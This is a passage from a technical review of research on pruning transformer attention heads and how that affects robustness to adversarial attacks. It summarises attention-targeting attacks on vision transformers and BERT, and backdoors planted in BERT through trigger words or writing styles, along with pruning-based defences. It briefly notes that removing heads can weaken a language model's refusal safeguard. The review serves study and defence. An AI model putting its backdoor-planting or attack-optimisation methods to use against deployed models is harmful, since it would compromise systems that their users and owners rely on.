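On the vision transformer, the extra step raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.5% to 27.9% with 20% of the weights removed. At the highest level of pruning, which the text gives as 60% and the table as 50%, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 25.9%. These gains are small. Both versions choose weights using attacked inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how much better this is than using clean images.

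*S2AP* also tests removing whole units, though not heads. With HYDRA's scores and the extra step, a ResNet18 with enough channels removed to cut computation to a quarter had 50.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 49.4% for the unpruned network. Cutting computation to a fifteenth lowered accuracy to 39.8%. The pruned networks had additional adversarial training, which may explain the gain at a quarter. Still, removing whole units doesn't have to make a model less robust when the scores reflect attacks and the cut is moderate.

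### Weak attacks and unstable baselines

*Adversarial pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 methods that aim to keep pruned networks robust. Thirteen can remove whole structures such as filters. Only nine of the original papers used AutoAttack, partly because some predate it. Most relied on PGD, and three ran it for fewer than ten steps, so their robust accuracies may be too high. The papers also used different datasets, networks and attack settings, which makes their results hard to compare.

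Piras and colleagues built a benchmark that runs AutoAttack on every pruned model at the same perturbation limit, and also runs an attack that looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the model. The benchmark mainly uses ResNet18 and VGG16, neither of which has attention heads.

Text has no equivalent standard, so scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other, though comparisons within one paper remain useful. Under TextFooler, ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 28.6% on AG News in the tests by Xi and colleagues, 19.1% in those by Li and colleagues and 14.9% in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*. These baselines differ by up to 13.7 points, which is more than the 12.4 points that robust early-bird tickets gained on the same data.

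The largest gain was on IMDB, where the robust early-bird ticket scored between 63.0% and 63.8% under all three attacks. Such similar scores are unusual because the attacks differed considerably in strength against ordinary BERT. One possible explanation is that the pruned model's output scores are so extreme that none of the attacks can identify which words matter. Testing the pruned model on the altered reviews that fooled ordinary BERT would help check this. If many of them also fool the pruned model, its true robustness is lower than 63%.

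### From single weights to whole heads

Pruning a whole head is one way of pruning weights, so a BERT that stays robust without some of its heads also shows that weights can be pruned safely. A BERT that stays robust after individual weights are pruned doesn't show that whole heads can be removed, because weight pruning can remove just the part of a head that an attack exploits and keep the rest. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* prunes individual weights because this worked better than pruning whole units.

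The location of expendable weights is also a poor guide to which heads to prune. On SST-2, the weight-pruning method removed a larger share of the weights in higher layers, while Xi and colleagues removed heads mainly from the bottom layers.

Under both kinds of pruning, a robust subnetwork can exist that selection on ordinary inputs fails to find. Each of the two 2022 papers compared selection on attacked inputs with selection on ordinary inputs, using three datasets. Selection on attacked inputs gave the more robust model in all six comparisons, and selection on ordinary inputs left BERT less robust than before pruning in five of them. The exception was AG News in the tests by Xi and colleagues, where accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.6% to 31.0%, but with 500 test articles this difference could be chance.

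Xi and colleagues recommend removing only a sixth to a quarter of heads. As they pruned more, robustness first rose and then dropped sharply, while clean accuracy declined gradually. Michel and colleagues had removed up to 60% of BERT's heads on a film-review task, without any retraining, before clean accuracy fell noticeably. Many heads that look redundant on ordinary inputs may therefore be useful under attack. However, Xi and colleagues also removed neurons at the same time, which may have made their models less able to tolerate the loss of heads.

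## Measurements of single heads under attack

Attacks on transformers can work through many heads at once, so pruning a few may not stop an attack. In at least one robust model, the heads that contribute most to robustness are in a layer whose output is nearly the same for every image, so it is hard to tell from ordinary inputs whether those heads are worth keeping. Most of these measurements come from unpruned models, so their implications for pruning are inferences.

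### How one token can capture a head

A head's attention weight on a position grows exponentially with that position's score, the scaled dot product of a query and a key. One altered token can therefore draw most of a head's attention if its score rises far enough above the others.

Suppose a vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches and adds a class token, for 197 positions in all. If a query scores every key at 0, each position gets about 0.5% of the attention. If an attacker raises one key's score to $s$ and the others stay at 0, that position's weight becomes

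$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+196}$$

The altered token receives 43% of the head's attention weight at a score of 5 and 99% at a score of 10. At 99%, the head's output is almost entirely the altered token's value vector, which the attacker also influences.

To capture the whole head, the altered key must score highly with most queries. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) studied when this is possible in a simplified head with random inputs. Each input feature has mean $\mu$ and variance 1. The query matrix multiplies the input by $-w$ and the key matrix multiplies it by $w$, so the queries cluster around $-w\mu$ and the keys around $w\mu$. The gap between the clusters is $2w|\mu|$ in each feature, while the standard deviation within each cluster is $w$.

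When $\mu$ is large, all the queries lie in roughly the same direction from any key, so moving one key towards them raises its score with all of them. When $\mu$ is near zero, the clusters overlap, and moving a key towards some queries takes it further from others. The attacker aimed to make one token receive at least 99% of the attention from at least 95% of the queries. The change required shrank as $\mu$, $w$ or the number of dimensions increased.

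Trained image transformers seem to meet these conditions. In the first layer of ViT-B, the largest singular value of the combined query and key matrices is 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards. In DeiT-B it reaches 175. Pruning without retraining does not change the query and key matrices of the remaining heads, so those heads probably stay about as easy to capture.

### Attention-Fool

Ordinary gradient attacks tend to miss this weakness. An attacker can change a head's output by altering either its attention weights or the values it averages. Lovisotto and colleagues found that in most layers the part of the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the part through the values. PGD therefore mostly attacks the values and treats the attention weights as fixed.

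This happens because, in a softmax, a position's attention weight $a$ changes with its own score at a rate of $a(1-a)$. The rate is 0.25 when the position has half the attention, but only 0.005 when it has 1/197 of it. When an altered token gets little attention, the attack therefore gets almost no signal that raising the token's score would help.

Lovisotto and colleagues' attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the problem by using the scores before the softmax. For head $h$ in layer $l$, it tries to increase

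$$\mathcal{L}^{hl}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}B^{hl}_{j i^*}$$

where $B^{hl}_{j i^*}$ is the score that query $j$ gives to the altered token $i^*$, and $n$ is the number of queries. The attack combines this quantity over all heads and layers and adds it to the usual cross-entropy loss. Another version counts only the query of the class token.

The attacker in these experiments knows the model and may put any pixel values in one 16-by-16 square in the top left corner of the image. The usual threat model instead lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. The square covers 0.5% of a standard image and 0.17% of a larger one. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. Every attack runs 250 steps of PGD. Momentum makes each step follow an average of recent gradients.

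| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | Momentum and Attention-Fool (class token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 73.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 13.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, larger images | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-T | 69.4% | 19.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 36.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, larger images | 82.0% | 58.8% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

Attacking the attention helped most on ViT-B with larger images. On DeiT-B, momentum helped much more than attacking the attention did. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, reduced DeiT-B's remaining 13.1% accuracy to zero with AutoPGD and a loss based on the classifier's margin, without targeting the attention, so the 13.1% wasn't real robustness.

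Attacking attention alone was enough against another kind of model, DETR, which finds objects in an image by passing the output of a convolutional network to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues targeted only the attention in the transformer's first layer. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image lowered mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, from 54.4 to 2.1. A standard attack, which targets the model's predictions, lowered it to 31.8. On another version the difference was much smaller, with scores of 29.5 under the attention attack and 34.9 under the standard one.

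### One head or many

Whether pruning could remove this weakness depends on how many heads the attack needs. Lovisotto and colleagues compared nine ways of combining the loss over heads and layers. An average gives every head equal weight. A maximum counts only the head or layer with the highest loss. A smooth maximum, $\log\sum_i e^{x_i}$, favours the highest values but still counts the rest. These are the accuracies under attack with momentum:

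| Across layers | Across heads | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum | Smooth maximum | 0.1% | 19.3% |
| Smooth maximum | Average | 0.2% | 17.8% |
| Smooth maximum | Maximum | 3.3% | 36.6% |
| Average | Smooth maximum | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Average | Average | 0.1% | 17.5% |
| Average | Maximum | 2.4% | 23.8% |
| Maximum | Smooth maximum | 15.6% | 27.1% |
| Maximum | Average | 13.8% | 26.1% |
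| Maximum | Maximum | 45.5% | 58.5% |

The attack was weakest when it targeted a single head at each step and strongest when it targeted many. The table doesn't rule out a serious weak point in a single head, however. PGD with momentum left ViT-B at 3.1% without any attention loss, so adding the one-head loss made the attack weaker. The maximum selects the head that already gives the altered token the highest score, which may not be a head that matters for the answer. Raising that score further probably leads the attack away from more useful changes.

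Results for single layers are also mixed. Targeting only the first layer reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 0.0%, while targeting only the second left it at 39.1%. The most effective single layer to target in DeiT-B was the eighth, which reduced accuracy to 18.4%, slightly lower than targeting all layers. Lovisotto and colleagues found no pattern that would let an attacker choose the layer in advance. For DETR, they used the maximum across heads because it worked better there. The weakness may therefore be concentrated in a few heads in some models and spread out in others.

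They did not prune any heads, but the mechanism suggests how pruning could help or hurt. A head that normally attends to background patches may add almost nothing on ordinary images, so its importance score on those images is low. If an attack redirects the head to an altered token, the head passes on that token's value vector. Pruning the head would remove one route for the attack.

Pruning could also give an attacker more influence. Suppose a layer has 12 heads and an attack captures three of them. If the engineer has already pruned six of the other nine as redundant, the attacker controls half of the remaining heads instead of a quarter. Accuracy on clean inputs doesn't show whether pruning removed the heads an attack would capture or the other heads, because that depends on the attack.

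### Disrupting attention inside BERT

In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) interfered with BERT's attention using HackAttend, a method that blocks selected connections between words inside the model and leaves the input text unchanged. Someone who can only edit the text can't use it, so it is not an adversarial attack in the usual sense. Liong and colleagues present it as a way to study the model rather than as a realistic attack.

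HackAttend first ranks layers and heads by how much masking each one lowers BERT's confidence in the right answer. It then computes the gradient for each cell of a head's attention matrix, where a cell represents one word attending to another, and masks the 1% of cells with the largest gradients. If BERT still answers correctly, HackAttend continues through the ranking.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after masking | Correct answers overturned |
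|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM, questions about dialogues | 64.7% | 0.7% | 98.9% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 39.6% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| ReClor, logical reasoning | 51.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| SST-2, film review sentences | 93.9% | 67.8% | 27.4% |

Liong and colleagues suggest that disturbing the connections between words matters less on SST-2 because sentiment depends mostly on a few keywords. On the three other tasks, which require the model to relate different parts of a longer text, the masks that worked were most often in the last layer.

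The success rates are high partly because the method made repeated attempts on answers that were already uncertain. Choosing layers, heads and cells at random still overturned 61.7% of correct answers on DREAM, 77.9% on ReClor and 88.4% on HellaSwag. BERT was also not very accurate on these tasks before the attack.

The changes may also be larger than 1%. On ReClor, Liong and colleagues report an average of 2,151 changed cells per attention matrix. That is about 13% of the 16,384 cells in the matrix for their longest inputs, which have 128 tokens. The figure may be a sum over several matrices, although they describe it as an average per matrix.

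These results are compatible with those of Michel and colleagues, who could cut any one layer of BERT to a single head with no significant loss of accuracy. They removed the same heads for every input and measured average accuracy, while HackAttend searches for the most damaging mask for each input separately. A head that has little effect on average accuracy can still be decisive for some inputs.

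Masking cells also differs from pruning. It happens before the softmax, so the attention a blocked word would have received goes to other words. The head keeps running and passes on a distorted output, which may do more harm than no output. HackAttend therefore shows that BERT is sensitive to disturbances in its heads, but it doesn't show that removing those heads would be dangerous.

### Heads after adversarial training

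If adversarial training makes heads more different, a robust model may have fewer heads that can be pruned safely. Croce and Hein compared an ordinary DeiT-S with one adversarially trained on pixel changes of up to 4/255. They looked at where the class token attends in each of the six heads of the last block. In the ordinary model, most of the attention maps were sparse and similar. In the robust model, the maps were easier to interpret, and different heads responded to different objects or parts of the image.

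XCiT, a related design whose heads compare features instead of positions, showed a similar contrast. In visualisations of the size of each patch's key vector in the last attention block, the ordinary model had strong responses at random positions. The robust model didn't, and its heads picked out complementary details.

This suggests that the ordinary DeiT-S has more duplicate heads in its last block, so engineers could safely remove more of them. But Croce and Hein did not prune either model, and they judged the similarity of the maps by eye from example images instead of calculating it. Heads with the same attention map can still produce different outputs because they have different value matrices, and a head with a distinct map may be redundant if later layers do not use its output.

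One test of the idea would be to remove the same number of heads from both models and measure clean and robust accuracy. The robust DeiT-S is a suitable starting point because it has robustness that pruning could reduce. It classified 66.4% of clean images correctly and 35.6% under attack at 4/255. It also kept 21.4% accuracy against patches whose position the attacker could choose, although its training included only small pixel changes. The ordinary DeiT-S scored zero against the same patches.

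### Robustness in the first layers of CLIP

In CLIP, the model that matches images with text, adversarial training has nearly the opposite effect on the first attention block. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard image encoder with two versions fine-tuned on adversarial examples, FARE and TeCoA, to find out which parts of those versions make them robust.

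Researchers replaced the parts of standard CLIP with those of FARE one at a time, starting from the input. After each replacement, they attacked the model with pixel changes of up to 4/255 on Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Standard CLIP had 0% accuracy under attack. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised this to 55.0%. Replacing the attention module of the first block as well raised it to 80.7%, and replacing the remaining layers added little.

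The replacements are cumulative, so the experiment doesn't show how much FARE's first attention module would contribute without its embedding layer. But it does show that most of the measured robustness comes from the start of the network. On Flowers102, a collection of flower photographs unlike the fine-tuning data, replacing more of the deeper layers gradually lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

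The two parts seem to work differently. FARE's embedding layer strengthens coarse patterns in the image and weakens fine ones, where much of an adversarial perturbation lies. The first attention module responds little to the image's content. Nie and colleagues compared its outputs for 500 random images with that for a plain white image. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.95 in FARE and 0.37 in standard CLIP. In a separate test, the outputs for two random images had a similarity of 0.985 in FARE, 0.98 in TeCoA and 0.37 in standard CLIP.

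The standard model's early processing appears to happen in later layers of the robust versions. Its first block resembled their third to sixth blocks more than their first.

But the accuracies under attack are probably too high. Nie and colleagues describe the attack as AutoAttack, but the averages in their main results match those from only one of its four attacks, AutoPGD with cross-entropy loss. Over 16 datasets, that attack lowered FARE's accuracy only from 56.2% to 52.8%. The robust DeiT-S of Croce and Hein lost 30.8 points on ImageNet at the same limit. The data and models differ, but such a small loss suggests that the attack on FARE was weak.

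AutoPGD also seems to have overstated the robustness of one defence that Nie and colleagues tested. The defence kept 48.4% accuracy under AutoPGD but only 39.2% under ordinary PGD, which is usually the weaker attack. The rise from 0% to 80.7% is so large that the early layers probably do matter, but a full AutoAttack on each mixed model could give much lower numbers.

### Replacing a layer's attention with a constant

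Nie and colleagues also built a defence that comes close to pruning an entire attention layer. It keeps standard CLIP's weights and makes two changes: it slightly blurs the input image, and it combines the output $h$ of the first attention layer with a fixed matrix $A$:

$$\hat h=\alpha A+\beta h$$

In one version, $A$ is FARE's output for a plain white image, $\alpha$ is 1.2 and $\beta$ is 0. The layer's own output then has no effect on the answer, so an engineer could delete its heads and store $A$ instead. Averaged over 16 datasets, this version classified 64.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 69.8% for standard CLIP and 56.2% for FARE. Under the same AutoPGD attack, it classified 55.6% correctly, slightly more than FARE.

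Nie and colleagues tested the blur and the constant separately:

| Change to CLIP | Caltech256, clean | Caltech256, attacked | EuroSAT, clean | EuroSAT, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.0% | 54.8% | 0.0% |
| Constant only | 88.3% | 44.2% | 42.2% | 1.8% |
| Blur only | 87.3% | 57.5% | 52.0% | 16.8% |
| Both | 86.9% | 82.5% | 46.2% | 36.7% |

The constant had almost no effect on clean accuracy for the everyday objects in Caltech256, but lowered it by 12.6 points on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, and by 6.7 points on photographs of food. An engineer who tested only on Caltech256 could wrongly conclude that the first layer's attention is also redundant for satellite images.

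This result is encouraging for pruning because it shows that making a layer's attention insensitive to the image can improve robustness. But ordinary head pruning replaces a head's output with zeros rather than a carefully chosen constant, and later layers may depend on that constant even though it carries no information about the image. Nie and colleagues did not compare the two replacements.

### Shapley values for heads

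To find out which heads in FARE's first block contribute to its robustness, Nie and colleagues calculated their Shapley values. A Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the result of a group effort among the members. For a head, it is the average change in performance when that head joins a group of other heads, taken over every order in which the heads could be switched on. If $v(S)$ is the accuracy on adversarial examples with only the heads in set $S$ switched on, and $N$ is the set of all $H$ heads, the Shapley value of head $h$ is

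$$\phi_h=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{h\}}\frac{|S|!\,(H-|S|-1)!}{H!}\bigl[v(S\cup\{h\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Shapley values can differ from the results of removing one head at a time. Suppose heads A and B are duplicates, and accuracy under attack is 60% with either or both of them and 20% with neither. Removing either head alone leaves accuracy at 60%, so both look redundant. But whichever head is added first raises accuracy by 40 points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each head a Shapley value of 20 points.

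A high Shapley value therefore doesn't mean a head is irreplaceable. In the example, an engineer could safely remove A or B but not both, and neither measure shows this by itself. The calculation also requires much more compute as the number of heads grows. Even 12 heads have 4,096 possible combinations, so researchers often estimate the values from a sample of them.

Nie and colleagues found that the heads with the highest Shapley values on attacked Caltech256 images were those that attended most strongly to plain white regions. A few heads had negative values, meaning they slightly reduced robustness. The attention of these heads was more spread out and followed the content of the image, as in standard CLIP.

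Nie and colleagues call this causal evidence that ignoring fine detail in favour of stable regions makes the model robust. The Shapley values support a causal claim about the heads, because calculating them involves switching heads on and off. The explanation about white regions is less certain, because it relies on inspecting the attention maps of the heads with the highest and lowest values.

One argument is that a small change makes little relative difference to a pixel already close to maximum brightness. An attacker can't brighten a white pixel but can still darken it by 4/255, as large a change as anywhere else in the image. The layer's output is also nearly the same for any two random images, whether or not they have white backgrounds. This insensitivity to the image may matter more than the white regions.

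### Whether clean scores would remove these heads

A ranking based on clean inputs might not remove a head that attends to blank background, even though such a head seems like an obvious candidate for pruning. The result depends on how the ranking scores heads. Nie and colleagues did not rank these heads by their effect on clean accuracy, so the answer has to come from the ranking formulas.

The gradient score of Michel and colleagues multiplies a head's output by the gradient of the loss. A head with a large constant output can score highly because later layers were trained with that output present, and removing it would disrupt them. If the constant is small, the head would score low and be pruned early. The combined score of Choi and colleagues gives extra protection to heads with focused attention, so it might keep a head that attends almost entirely to one blank region.

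A test that replaces each head's output with its average over many images would probably mark these heads as redundant, because their output hardly changes. The test could be right, since replacing a constant with the same constant doesn't affect robustness either. An engineer could then delete the heads' query and key matrices and keep their average outputs. But it is dangerous to choose heads with this test and then set their outputs to zero.

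In a small transformer with two heads, Zhang and colleagues could safely remove only the head with the more stable attention, which seems to contradict the result from CLIP. The results may differ because the small transformer depends on a head whose attention follows the content of the input. In CLIP, the image patches also pass through the first block by the residual connection, and many later layers can still analyse them, so a head in that block can ignore the image without depriving the model of information.

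Before deciding whether to keep a stable head, an engineer would therefore need to know whether other parts of the model can perform the functions that the head does not.

### Different heads for different inputs

A head that is redundant for one input may be necessary for another. In *Input-specific Attention Subnetworks for Adversarial Detection*, Biju, Sriram and colleagues (2022) used this variation to detect adversarial text. For each input, they found a set of BERT's heads that was enough to reproduce the model's answer, rather than pruning the model once.

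They give each of BERT's 144 heads a gate $g$ between 0 and 1, controlled by an adjustable number $p$:

$$g=\frac{1}{1+\bigl(\frac{1-p}{p}\bigr)^6}$$

The sixth power pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, so $p=0.6$ gives a gate of 0.92 and $p=0.4$ gives one of 0.08. For each input, the method adjusts the gates for ten steps to make the model's answer more certain, while the model's weights stay fixed. It then keeps the heads whose gates are at least 80% of the highest value, with at least one head in every layer. If the answer changes, it lowers the threshold to keep more heads.

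Usually only 20 to 40 heads remained. Biju and colleagues could remove more than 70% of BERT's heads for most inputs without changing the answer, a larger share than Michel and colleagues could remove for a whole dataset without retraining. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Biju and colleagues' method optimises the gates for the same answer it then checks. Still, the sets of remaining heads differed between inputs, so a head removed for one input may be kept for another.

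The detector uses three kinds of information. It looks at the gate settings. It also switches off the heads that were on in BERT's middle layers, switches on those that were off, and checks whether the answer changes. Finally, it compares the answers that separate classifiers give at each layer of this altered model. This last comparison was fairly informative, since more than two layers disagreed with the model's final answer for 52.5% of adversarial inputs and 23.1% of ordinary ones.

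Biju and colleagues tested the detector on ten language tasks and 11 kinds of attack, including TextFooler. Its accuracy averaged 83.3% over the ten tasks and ranged from 72.6% on MultiNLI to 91.8% on AG News, a wider range than the 80% to 90% they describe. With only the gate settings, it averaged 76.5% and ranged from 66.4% to 83.1%. Used alone, each of the other two features was less accurate than the gate settings on every task. Most of the detector's accuracy therefore seems to come from the choice of heads.

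The detector would probably do worse against an attacker who knew about it. The adversarial examples in the test only had to fool BERT, but such an attacker could search for examples that fool both BERT and the detector. The detector also did worse on unfamiliar attacks. When Biju and colleagues trained it on a quarter of the attack types, its accuracy on the others was between 57.4% and 66.8%. Some of the adversarial examples may be invalid, because some attacks replace words with antonyms, which can change the correct answer.

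The main implication for pruning is that a single list of redundant heads hides differences between inputs. Pruning could also weaken this kind of detector, since a pruned model has fewer heads whose use could reveal an attack.

The experiment gives another reason not to reuse old adversarial examples on a pruned model. Changing which heads were active altered the model's answer more often for adversarial inputs than for ordinary ones, so pruning may stop some of the old examples from working.

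### Redundant heads and attacks that transfer

An attacker can also use redundant heads to make adversarial examples that work on other models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* by shuffling attention weights between heads while computing an attack. At each step, a head in a shuffled layer might receive the weights of another head in the same layer but keep its own values. The shuffle was random and changed each time, so the perturbation had to work on many slightly different versions of the model.

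They made the adversarial examples on a vision transformer, with pixel changes of up to 16/255, and tested them on other transformers and on convolutional networks. Shuffling more layers and more heads generally made the examples transfer better, but the benefit shrank when they shuffled too much, such as all the heads in about half of the layers.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the heads. If many heads attend to the same regions, exchanging their attention weights changes the model only slightly, and the attack learns to use features the heads share. They conclude that adversarial perturbations don't depend on specific heads.

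The result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it. The heads to exchange were chosen at random, not by similarity. Randomly setting some attention scores to zero also improved transfer, as did adding random dropout to the feed-forward layers. The benefit may therefore come from varying the model during the attack, whether or not its heads are alike. Comparing shuffles among similar heads with shuffles among dissimilar ones would help distinguish the two explanations.

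Liu and colleagues combined head shuffling with several other techniques in their final attack. It succeeded 85.0% of the time on average against seven models other than the one used to make the adversarial examples, compared with 47.9% for the basic attack they started from. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from shuffling heads.

If Liu and colleagues are right about similar heads, removing duplicates would do little to stop an attack, because the remaining heads would respond to the same features. An attacker with access to the original model could also randomly switch off heads while computing the attack to produce examples likely to work on many pruned copies.

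## Heads tied to one weakness or one safeguard

Removing a few heads can make a model much harder to fool with one type of attack. In one version of CLIP, switching off eight of 144 heads raised accuracy from 46.9% to 66.8% on images with misleading words added, with no loss on ordinary images. Removing other heads can weaken a safeguard, such as a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Accuracy on ordinary inputs reveals neither effect, and most of the gains were measured in tests where the attacker did not adapt to the missing heads.

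### Backdoors in BERT

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a particular word, to some training examples and changes their labels to a chosen answer. The model then gives that answer when the trigger appears and otherwise works normally. The same trigger works on nearly all inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a new change to each one.

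Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, planted backdoors in BERT models that classify reviews as positive or negative. In one example, adding "Entirely" to the start of a favourable review changed the model's answer to negative. The triggers worked on 96.8% to 100% of test reviews, depending on the dataset. On reviews without triggers, the models' accuracy was within one point of models without backdoors, so an ordinary test would not have exposed the backdoors.

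To find the heads involved, Lyu and colleagues looked for heads in which most tokens attend to the same token. If $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in a text of $n$ tokens, a head focuses on token $t$ when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\arg\max_j A_{ij}=t\bigr]>\alpha$$

The left side is the share of tokens whose largest attention weight falls on $t$, and $\alpha$ is a chosen threshold. A head counts only if it passes this test in enough sentences. It "drifts" if its focus moves to the trigger once someone inserts it into the text.

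The study sorted the heads by what they focus on in clean text. Semantic heads focus on strongly positive or negative words, such as "brilliant". Separator heads focus on punctuation or on the markers that BERT adds to the start and end of a text. Non-semantic heads focus on any other word.

On film reviews, 86% of the backdoored models had at least one drifting separator head, compared with 1% of the clean models. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) similarly reports that about 94% of 95 backdoored models, and none of 94 clean models, had heads in which most tokens attended mainly to the trigger. In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models* (2023), the effect was concentrated in the top 1% of heads, where attention to the trigger far exceeded attention to other tokens.

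### Removing the drifting heads

Lyu and colleagues then removed the drifting heads and measured how many more reviews containing the trigger the model classified correctly. The table shows the gain in percentage points:

| Drifting heads removed | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Separator | 22.3 | 15.0 | 21.6 | 16.5 |
| Non-semantic | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
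| All three types | 30.8 | 23.2 | 32.0 | 21.7 |

Lyu and colleagues suggest that separator heads mattered most because there were more of them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because recovery per head was also higher. The IMDB models had an average of 13.9 drifting separator heads and 4.9 drifting semantic heads, so recovery was about 1.6 points per separator head and 0.4 per semantic head.

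Most of the drifting heads were in the last three of BERT's 12 layers. When Lyu and colleagues pruned one layer at a time, pruning those three also had the largest effect. Separator heads occurred throughout the network, but only those in the final few layers drifted.

The recovery was far from complete. The attack's success rate implies that the IMDB models started with 3.2% accuracy on triggered reviews. If so, pruning raised it to about 34%, which is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the trigger still controlled many of the answers.

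Some of the gain may also come from general damage to the model. A model so damaged that it was only guessing would score 50% on triggered reviews, which would look like a recovery from 3%. The pruning was unusually severe, because Lyu and colleagues also blocked the part of the residual connection that lined up with each head. They did not report clean accuracy after pruning or compare the result with removing random heads. They pruned the heads to measure their influence and did not propose the procedure as a defence.

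### Pruning without knowing the trigger

Lyu and colleagues used the real triggers to identify the heads, but someone who downloads a backdoored model doesn't know the trigger. In *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) developed PURE, a method that needs only clean text. They had noticed that many heads that focus on the trigger spread their attention widely when the trigger is absent.

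PURE measures this spread at the marker that begins each text, because the classifier bases its answer on that position. If the marker gives attention $a_j$ to token $j$, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(a_j-\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)^2$$

The score is 0 when a head spreads its attention evenly over a text's $n$ tokens and $1/n$ when all of it goes to one token, so the maximum for a 256-token text is about 0.0039. One head in the last layer scored above 0.0035 on triggered text and below 0.0005 on clean text.

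The method removes the head with the lowest variance on clean text, checks accuracy, and repeats until accuracy falls below a threshold. It then removes the same heads from the downloaded model and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. The method removes heads that appear inactive on ordinary inputs to improve security as well as speed.

Some harmful heads remain after pruning. The accuracy threshold may stop the pruning before it reaches them, and a head that is useful on clean text can also respond to the trigger. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one head attends to the word "bad" in an ordinary review and to the trigger when it is present. PURE therefore also penalises concentrated attention during fine-tuning, so its results don't show the effect of pruning alone.

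### How much pruning adds to fine-tuning

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways of pruning heads without knowing the trigger. They used two backdoors with no trigger word. One responds to an unusual sentence structure and the other to a writing style, such as that of the Bible. The table shows how often BERT labelled negative film-review sentences as positive when the trigger was present, so lower is better:

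| Method | Structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| PURE | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| Pruning by gradient | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Pruning more in deeper layers | 37.4% | 33.0% |

Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% for all of these methods. Pruning by gradient most resembles ordinary head pruning, because it removes the heads whose key weights have the smallest gradients on clean data. It lowered the error rate for the structure trigger by ten points compared with fine-tuning alone.

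However, training with a higher learning rate did nearly as well without removing any heads. It came within 1.7 points of the best pruning method for the structure trigger and 0.1 points for the style trigger. Results with the higher learning rate varied by almost four points, so these differences could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may come from retraining, as in the experiments on other kinds of attack. Even a model without a backdoor would misclassify some of the rewritten sentences, but Chapagain and colleagues don't report how many.

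The choice of baseline can make pruning look much more effective. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) also tested PURE on BERT with the structure trigger. After PURE, the attack still succeeded 35.3% of the time, close to the 34.5% that Chapagain and colleagues measured. But Jin and colleagues started from 94.2%, so PURE seemed to remove 59 points instead of seven. Chapagain and colleagues' baseline model had already been fine-tuned on clean data, which probably removed much of the backdoor.

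### Correcting heads instead of deleting them

Jin and colleagues compared the attention patterns of pairs of heads in Llama2-7B and found that a backdoor trigger can make many heads behave alike. With one backdoor, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads was 0.91 on clean inputs and 0.99 on triggered ones. Several heads may therefore carry the same backdoor. If so, removing one would leave the others working.

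Jin and colleagues' method flags heads that resemble another head and also have a high gradient importance score. It then trains the flagged heads to attend more like heads classed as safe, and fine-tunes the model on a small number of clean examples. With the structure trigger, this lowered the attack's success rate to 15.7% on BERT and 20.2% on Llama2-7B, compared with 35.3% and 40.2% for PURE. With a trigger word, the gap on BERT was smaller, at 11.2% compared with 17.0% for PURE. They suggest that PURE is weaker against a sentence-level trigger because the trigger spreads attention over many words, so no single token stands out.

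The flagged heads also contribute to accuracy on clean inputs. When Jin and colleagues corrected these heads' attention but skipped the fine-tuning, the clean accuracy of BERT with the structure backdoor fell from 89.3% to 81.1%. With fine-tuning, it was 90.0%.

PURE targets heads that look idle on clean text, while Jin and colleagues target heads that look important on the input that may contain a trigger. The two rules don't conflict, because a head that is idle on clean text can be decisive on an input with a trigger.

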